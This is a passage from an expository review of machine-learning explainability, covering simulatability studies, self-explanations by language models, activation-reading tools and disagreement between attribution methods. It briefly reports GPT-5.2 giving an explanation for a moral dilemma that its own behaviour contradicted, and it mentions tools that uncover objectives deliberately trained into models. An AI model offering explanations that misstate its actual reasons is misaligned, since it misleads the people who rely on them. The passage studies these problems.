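The number of features also mattered. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output, made estimates furthest from the model's, and had the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. They tested laypeople and a single linear model, so doctors or loan officers who know a model well might do better.

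### What a short explanation leaves out

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a formula for choosing a rule-based model f that balances error against size:

minimise over f: (share of cases that f gets wrong) + λ · size(f)

If λ is 0.01, an extra condition is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. LIME's complexity penalty has a similar purpose. The formula also works for fitting a short rule to another model's decisions. Suppose the lender's sixteen possible applicants are equally common and we measure size by the number of conditions.

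| Rule imitating the lender | Conditions | Decisions wrong | Chosen when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 3 of 16 | above 0.063 |
| Refuse a short history with high utilisation | 2 | 1 of 16 | 0.031 to 0.063 |
| Refuse these only if there is also a delinquency or many inquiries | 4 | none | below 0.031 |

The middle rule is easy to remember and correct for fifteen of the sixteen applicants. The remaining applicant, who has a short history and high utilisation but no other marks, would wrongly expect a refusal.

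Rudin argues that any explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell when. This argument is strong against surrogates presented as covering every input, but weaker against true but partial statements, such as "many recent inquiries add 2.5 points". Those do little harm if readers know how much they leave out.

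Users often don't know what an explanation leaves out, and they may prefer the version that omits more. Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that human ratings of explanations are biased towards simple descriptions, so a developer who relies on ratings may end up with explanations that persuade users without informing them. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to simplify an explanation to increase trust if users can't understand the simplified version's limitations. They suggest also offering more detailed versions and judging a method over the whole range from simple to detailed.

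### How much detail a formula needs

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, measured how much detail it takes to convey a model correctly. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. One language model described the formula in words, and another tried to reconstruct it from the description. A program then compared the two formulas on 200 random inputs. A description passed if the outputs never differed by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the outcome. After a failure, the first model wrote a more detailed description, up to the fifth level:

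1. the overall trend
2. each term and its direction
3. the relative size of the effects
4. curves and joint effects
5. a full account of every term

Of 250 runs, 84.0% produced a description that passed, and 57.2% did so by the second level. A formula that multiplied two features always passed. The lowest rate, 62%, was for a dataset whose formulas had 12 to 17 parts, counting each number, variable and operation. The lender's formula has 13 parts, so even a model this small may be hard to convey in words.

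Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28. In four of the five datasets, the level required varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas, so the results partly reflect the unreliability of the language models. The descriptions also contained more than their levels suggest. Those that passed at the second level presumably included numbers, because terms and directions alone can't determine a formula's coefficients. No people took part, and a description that lets a language model recover a formula may still be too dense for a loan applicant.

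### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin's own proposal is to avoid the conflict by using a model that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. The model is then its own explanation and can't misdescribe itself. Her main example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
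- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicts an arrest only for these groups. An algorithm found it by minimising the formula above, with size measured as the number of rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool used by US courts that requires more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error. However, COMPAS is secret but not necessarily complicated, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short model can match a long questionnaire, but not that it can match the best opaque model.

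Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and says that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant when the features are meaningful. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by Hand in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complicated ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

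Recent results are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark for predictions from tables of data, and *TabAbax* (2026) gives the benchmark's standings on 51 datasets as of October 2026. The explainable boosting machine is a readable additive model, XGBoost combines many decision trees, and Kumo-Tabular, the overall leader, is a large pretrained model. All but Kumo-Tabular are tuned and combined versions.

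| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 Elo points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. By the same formula, the explainable boosting machine should beat XGBoost on about 35% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2%. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset, on average. Choosing a readable model over XGBoost therefore sacrifices little accuracy, but choosing one over the newest models sacrifices much more. In one set of results from June 2025, the top method led XGBoost by only 123 points, compared with 598 now. Ratings from different dates are only roughly comparable, but the opaque models have clearly pulled ahead.

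A particular lender would still have to compare models on its own data rather than rely on these averages. It would also have to try several readable models, since Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among them for classification. Rudin adds that comparing models on fixed data leaves out what people gain by reading a model and then correcting the data. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Explanations of opaque models can sometimes prompt such corrections too, as happened when one showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

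A model that is readable in principle can also overwhelm its readers, as the eight visible coefficients did in the apartment experiments. Rudin accepts that people can handle only about seven items at once, but notes that a large set of rules can still give a short explanation of each case. In the lender's tree, an applicant with a long credit history needs only the first condition to see why they were approved. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people making decisions with a model should make their own estimate first, be warned about unusual cases, and see the coefficients only when they ask for them.

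The researchers don't recommend giving up on visible models, and they benefited from one themselves. Because they could see that the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, they were able to design apartments that the model would overprice.

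## Does an explanation help anyone predict what the model will do?

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured it by asking people to guess the apartment prices a model would predict. Researchers can test an explanation by comparing how well people predict the model's outputs with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict the model's output for a changed version of the input.

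Counterfactual simulation is the most direct test of whether an explanation conveys the input–output relationship, because the reader has to use that relationship to answer. Unlike the faithfulness tests, its result also depends on whether the reader understands the explanation. The lender's formula is a perfectly faithful account of the model, but it won't improve the predictions of someone who can't read formulas.

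### Measuring the gain

The accuracy of readers who have an explanation means little by itself, since they might have guessed as well without one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore use the normalised simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

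A gain of 1 means readers with the explanation predict perfectly, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it misleads them.

Suppose a reader knows that our applicant scored 9.5 and that the lender refuses anyone above 6. Without an explanation, the reader expects the lender to refuse every changed version of the application. With an explanation, the reader subtracts from 9.5 the number listed for each changed feature. The table shows how many predictions are correct with each of two lists, the Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) and the removal effects (4, 4, 3, 2.5).

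| Features changed | Cases | No explanation | Shapley values | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Both sets | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The Shapley values have a gain of (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75 over all ten cases. But their gain is 0 if the test changes only one feature at a time, and 1 if it always changes two. So a reported gain means little unless the report of the test also states which changed inputs it used.

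### Experiments with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiment designed to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions of a model's output. Some earlier studies tested people on the same cases the explanations covered, but an explanation can give away the answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal explained some cases and tested people on others. They measured people's accuracy before and after adding explanations to the same examples, and required an answer to every question. They also balanced the cases the model got right and wrong, so that nobody could do well just by giving the true label.

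Thirty-two undergraduates, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers about two tasks. In one, a model judged whether film review excerpts were positive. In the other, it predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each group of students saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, a rule, a similar example that the model had learned to use for comparison, a series of edits that changed the prediction, or a combination of these. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same answers split by type of data and again by type of test.

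| Explanation | Text | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3* | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Rule | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Similar example | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5* |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Combination | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two starred results are statistically significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032). Twenty comparisons would produce about one such result by chance even if no explanation helped. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed real benefits.

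In one example, the explanations didn't show how the model's rating would change when words were replaced. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the students had to predict its rating of an edited version that began "A teary film". One explanation was a rule that listed "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive rating, which didn't help the students predict the rating without that word. LIME gave small weights to five words, which didn't suggest that changing three of them would turn the rating negative, as it did. After seeing explanations, the students got only seven of thirteen answers right.

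The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions by the students. The combination was among the highest-rated explanations in both tasks but had no clear effect on the students' accuracy in either.

Some explanations in that experiment may have failed because they were unfaithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by using a simulated classifier. The 200 participants predicted whether the classifier would label each artificial line chart A or B. Highlighting marked the part of the chart that supposedly determined the label. For one group it covered exactly the right part, and for the others it overlapped that part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 charts with feedback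 and then predicted 20 more without it.

Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100% (perfect highlighting), but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did well above chance. Better faithfulness can't fix this, because the highlighting showed where to look but participants had to work out for themselves which pattern there meant A and which meant B. Some predicted accurately but still described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier had used.

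### Language models that explain their own answers

An explanation in words can state a relationship directly, and language models can write such an explanation for any answer they give. Mayne and colleagues tested these explanations from 18 models that were current in early 2026. Each model read a description of a case, such as a patient or an employee, gave one of two possible answers and explained its choice. The researchers paired the case with a similar one, usually a real record that differed in at most two features, and used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Five language models then predicted how the original model would answer the second case, with and without seeing its explanation.

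Each of the 18 models' explanations helped on average, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table gives results for five of the models as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
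| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column highly misleading. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Any reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again. However, the column may overstate the harm, because it also counts cases in which all five predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

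The average gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where the explanations of one model, Gemma 3 12B, had a gain of −30.4%. The gain also depends on how similar the two cases are. In a separate test with one model, it fell as the researchers allowed up to one, three and then five features to differ. If the second case is too different, the explanation may not contain the information the reader needs. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain its answer that the hummingbird is heavier. To predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also needs to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill.

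How much an explanation helps also depends on the predictor's ability. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 11.9 points but that of Gemini 3 Flash by only 4.8, because Gemini 3 Flash was already right much more often without them. The results may therefore not apply to people, who may start from a different accuracy and read explanations differently.

### People gain confidence but little accuracy

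Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) used both human and model readers. The yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", required some background knowledge. The 28 human participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a variation of the question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

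The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement in accuracy, but a gain of two percentage points in a study of this size could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, and it is worrying if accuracy hardly changed.

Language models acting as readers gained far more, about 31 points for a weaker one and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over explanations from three models. These figures come from a larger set of questions, and part of the gain may come from guessing more often, because the model readers first judged whether they could infer an answer at all. On the questions that people answered, human and model predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a model reader is a poor substitute for a person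 in this task.

The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also covers the new case. One explanation mentioned that a national programme provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible American pupils, and a participant applied this to a new question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer to the new question. A participant concluded from the comparison that GPT-4 would also judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

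The effect also depended on the kind of variation. Explanations helped people most, by 6 points, when the new question included extra background facts, but accuracy fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the variation.

### Influential sentences and influential words

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compares several forms of explanation, using a model as the reader. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each answer, a version of the Shapley value identified the most influential sentence and word in the passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted how the same model would answer a second question about the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each form of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 pairs of questions. The last column shows the results for Llama with DeepSeek-R1 as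 the reader.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Sentence and word, in a fixed template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Sentence and word, reworded fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Model's justification, after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |

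Sentences helped much more than words, and rewording the fixed template fluently removed most of its benefit. Sentences may have helped partly because they revealed the answer, and not only because they named larger factors. GPT-5-mini saw the two questions, the first answer and the explanation, but never the passage. A whole sentence from the passage can contain the answer to the second question, which a single word such as "Arthur" rarely does. The choice of sentence still mattered, since a random sentence added only 4.5 points for Llama.

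The rewording result fits this interpretation. One influential sentence stated that Arthur Woolf invented a method of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The fluent version kept only the patent, which answered the first question. This made it a tidier account of that answer, but a second question might ask about the invention. Sentences did have an advantage over words in this experiment, but that may be more because they gave people access to the passage than because they helped people understand the model.

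Step-by-step reasoning has the same problem. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task.

### Naming a cause without stating its effect

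The clearest evidence that naming factors differs from stating relationships comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026). The study tested whether certain tools help an AI agent predict how an edit to the prompt would affect a language model's response. These tools read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a response, and turn them into words or labelled concepts.

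The researchers first collected thousands of edits with known effects, mostly from real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers' system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

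The researchers then gave an agent a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurs, and the agent estimated the probability that the claim was true. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The researchers scored the estimates by how often a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

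| Agent | Transcript only | With tool 1 | With tool 2 | With tool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Tool 1 answers questions about activations, tool 2 describes them in sentences, and tool 3 lists the concepts active at each point. No tool improved any agent's score on 1,294 claims about Gemma, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. The result was the same for a second target model.

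To find out why, Karvonen and colleagues examined the sentences from tool 2 for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The tools' output almost always mentioned the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but the sentences explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 (0.6%). Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could already infer from the transcript.

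In one example, Gemma read a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected" and wrote a story about the star's secret charity work. Changing "crew" to "fans" removed the charity theme. The tool's descriptions mentioned philanthropy but didn't connect it to the word "crew", so the agent wrongly predicted that the change would make no difference.

Naming a factor can still be useful when nobody knows it is there. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find objectives or secrets that others had deliberately trained into a model, because the tools revealed concepts that appeared nowhere in the conversation. In the August experiment, the possible causes were already visible in the transcript, and the agent had to identify which of them would change the response.

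The experiment doesn't settle whether activations lack the causal relationship or current tools fail to reveal it. The agents could not rerun the target model, because that would have revealed the answer, and nobody knows how high a score a perfect explanation would allow. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to classify the tool's sentences, and they treat that analysis as exploratory.

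### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

A reader can predict an accurate model's outputs fairly well by working out the right answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models as the readers. They received a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, but no examples or explanations. On several datasets, they matched the classifier in more than 70% of test cases, even though the classifier was wrong in half of them. Always giving the right answer would have matched it in only 50%, so the readers must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

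When readers can predict much of a model's behavior from the task alone, the quality of an explanation may hardly affect their scores. One classifier labeled people as dentists, physicians or surgeons based on their biographies. One method explained "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Readers scored 0.712 on average with either method. Differences between methods were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

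Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" stops readers from predicting the classifier's answers by solving the task themselves, but an explanation can then help just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that reveals only which real class each label stands for. It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every genuine method they tested. They recommend including such an explanation as a control, testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using several models as readers.

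Another control replaces a model's explanation with one from a different model that gave the same answer. When Mayne and colleagues did this, the average gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, with similar drops for the other three families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That may be right, but about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model. Some of that remaining gain may still come from information about the original model, since two models that give the same answer may have reached it in similar ways.

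Karvonen and colleagues tested for self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two models on the same records of how one of them responds to edits, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. The two studies' tasks and methods differ too much for either result to refute the other.

A false explanation can also produce a gain, although Mayne and colleagues present the gain as a measure of faithfulness. The false reason given earlier, that the applicant's debts were too large for their income, could help people predict many of the lender's decisions, because applicants with such debts often have high utilisation too. It would mislead them about an applicant with a high income who has drawn all of their available credit. A tester can expose the error only by including such applicants.

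## Should an explanation stay the same when the input, the method or the model changes slightly?

The tests so far check whether a single explanation is true or useful. But a second attempt to explain the same refusal may produce a different list of factors, and a reader who sees both will wonder which to believe. The difference can arise in four ways.

| What changes | When a different explanation is justified |
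|---|---|
| The input, slightly | when the model treats the new input differently |
| The random seed of the explanation method | never, because the model and the case are the same |
| The explanation method | when the two methods measure different things |
| The model, through retraining | when the new model works differently |

### Small changes to the input

Bhatt and colleagues measure the first kind of stability by the largest change in the explanation among similar cases:

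sensitivity(x) = max over z in N(x) of D( g(x), g(z) )

N(x) = { z in the data : distance(x, z) ≤ r and f(z) = f(x) }

Here g(x) is the explanation for x, D is a distance between explanations, and r sets how similar the cases must be. Low sensitivity counts as good. A second version averages over the similar cases instead of taking the maximum.

The condition f(z) = f(x) excludes cases where the model's output changes, because a new output may need a new explanation. For example, Cheon and colleagues' loan model would approve one applicant at 66% utilisation but not at 55%, and an explanation that hardly changed between the two would hide this difference.

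Even with this condition, the least sensitive explanation isn't always the best. If f is the lender's decision, we compare our applicant with other refused applicants who differ in one feature. Removing the delinquency changes the Shapley values from (2, 2, 3, 2.5) to (2, 2, 0, 2.5), so the sensitivity is 3. That change is correct, because the second applicant has no delinquency. A list that never changed would have the lowest possible sensitivity, 0, but would give no information about individual applicants.

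The right explanation can also change when the score does not. An applicant with none of the four features and an applicant with only a short history both score 0, but higher utilisation would add nothing to the first score and 4 points to the second. The gradient for utilisation therefore jumps from 0 to 4, and a smoother explanation would be wrong about at least one of the two applicants.

Bhatt and colleagues also propose reducing sensitivity by explaining each case with the combined Shapley values of its nearest neighbours. This explanation varies less from case to case, but it partly describes other people's applications.

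### A new random seed

LIME alters the input at random, so two runs on the same case can give different weights. Knab and colleagues list this among LIME's main problems. They add that when an explanation changes, users often can't tell whether the sampling, the input or the model caused the change.

The kernel width σ affects how much LIME's explanation changes with the random seed. With σ at 0.25, a version of the input with one feature switched off gets a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about a ten-millionth of the original input's weight. When there are many features, few random versions fall close to the original, so those few determine the fit, and a new seed produces different ones. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that small widths make LIME less stable for this reason. A small width also makes LIME's feature weights approach the effects of removing single features,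 so a user who wants those effects needs more samples.

Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but only hides the variation, while drawing more samples reduces it. Another option is to choose the samples less randomly, as Khadka and colleagues do. Their method starts from points near the case, pushes each one just across the model's decision boundary and then just back again, and fits a linear model to the resulting pairs. They tested it on 18 neural networks against LIME and three of its variants. It ranked best on stability for 12 of the networks, and they report ties with the best rival in four cases. Part of the gain may come from explaining something different, since the fitted model describes the nearest stretch of boundary, which can be far from the case.

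### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

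Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The last column shows the result of each measure for our refused applicant's two lists, the Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) and the removal effects (4, 4, 3, 2.5), with k set to 2.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that both lists contain | 0 |
| Rank agreement | share that also have the same position | 0 |
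| Sign agreement | share that also have the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | −0.78 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.33 |

If k were 4, feature agreement and sign agreement would both be 1, because each list would then contain every feature.

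Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on two tables of data, news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until LIME's results settled, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some cases. The methods seemed to agree better on which five features mattered most, but the data had only seven features, so any two sets of five must share at least three. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP agreed closely about patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation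 of 0.001 across pixels.

On the tables, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either in the second. The first pair measures how fast the output changes, whereas the second measures how much each feature contributed. Sarpong and Commey argue that we should not expect methods that compute different quantities to agree. They advise anyone who finds a disagreement to check first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, and then to compare their value functions.

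*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to two sources, joint effects and correlated features, and reduces it by dividing the inputs into regions where these matter less. In the credit model, a split by utilisation is enough. Among applicants with high utilisation, the score is 4H + 3D + 2.5Q, and both the Shapley value and the removal effect for history are 4. The drawback is that the lender needs two explanations instead of one, and neither attributes any of the score to utilisation, because utilisation never varies within a region.

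Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct than it seems. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods can agree and all be wrong, and that one method can disagree with itself when its settings change. For our applicant, the gradient and removal effects are identical, but summing either list counts the 4 joint points twice.

Averaging the methods' results doesn't solve the problem either. The average of the applicant's two lists is (3, 3, 3, 2.5), which adds up to 11.5 rather than the score of 9.5. It also misstates the effect of a longer history.

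### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose the sampling version of SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%.

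A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theoretical basis or how recent it was. Another third were about one explanation matching their intuition, but relying on intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. About a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. This small sample suggests that few people began by asking what question each method answers.

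### Different types of model

Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values on the cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

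A faithful explanation should show some of this difference. Trees can represent a joint effect like the lender's 4·H·U, which a logistic regression without product terms cannot. Two models that both answer "refuse" may also have quite different scores. But the software differed too, with an exact algorithm for the trees and a sampling one for the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear fit, which makes every model look more linear.

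In another of the paper's experiments, XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had identical explanations. Thackshanaramana concludes that the disagreement comes from the type of model, not from randomness in training. But Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found in *The Attribution Impossibility* that XGBoost ignores the seed unless the developer tells it to sample rows or columns at random. Thackshanaramana used the default settings, which do no random sampling, so the models were probably identical, which would explain why their explanations were too.

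### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues study what happens when retraining does change the model. They rank features by their overall importance, for instance the average size of their SHAP values over many cases, and consider three demands on the ranking:

- It matches the model: if the model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- It survives retraining: the same ranking holds for every model that the training procedure might produce.
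- It ranks every feature: for any two features, it puts one above the other.

They call the third demand "complete", which adds one more meaning to that overworked word.

Suppose the lender's data include two utilisation figures, one from credit bureau A and one from credit bureau B, which almost always agree. Since either figure will do, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on A, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on B. The proof that no ranking can meet all three demands takes four steps.

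1. The ranking must order every pair, so suppose it puts A above B.
2. It must survive retraining, so it puts A above B for the second model too.
3. It must match the second model, which gives B more importance, so it must put B above A. This contradicts step 2.
4. If the ranking puts B above A instead, the first model gives the same contradiction.

If two models order a pair of features differently, no fixed order can match both. This argument doesn't depend on SHAP or on correlation, but correlation explains why equally good models differ. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the remaining errors. If an early tree uses feature A, it removes most of the signal that A and B share and leaves little for B to explain. A random choice early in training can therefore decide which feature looks important.

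Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean. It assumes only that there are models that rank the features in opposite orders. Their numerical bounds need further assumptions, such as that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. The Lean proofs show that the bounds follow from these assumptions, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. One formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, trees will split on the favoured one 5.3 times as often as on the other. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

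### How often rankings flip

If A and B are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to come out ahead. Two training runs then disagree about their order half the time, which is the worst case. When one feature matters more on average, flips are rarer. Let Δ be the average difference in importance and σ the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. The chance that a run reverses the usual order is then roughly

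flip rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Features therefore need to be similar in importance as well as correlated. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped in only 2%. In a set of Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found correlated features but no unstable pairs, because the features differed clearly in importance.

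They also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, randomly sampling rows and columns. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one correlated pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order. 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

The survey counts a dataset as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, and that pair may be far down the ranking. The survey therefore does not support the paper's opening claim that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair that flips slightly too often. But the survey can also count a stable pair as unstable. By their own calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, and a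 large dataset has hundreds of pairs.

Retraining a model can change its explanations much more than the explanation method's own randomness does. On the breast cancer data, 11% of the 435 pairs of features were unstable across 20 runs of a sampling version of SHAP on a single neural network. When the network was retrained 20 times instead, 87% were unstable.

### Averaging over retrained models

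Caraker and colleagues propose to give up the demand that every feature have its own rank. Their procedure trains about 25 models with different seeds, computes each feature's importance in each model and averages the results. For each pair, it then compares the average difference with its uncertainty:

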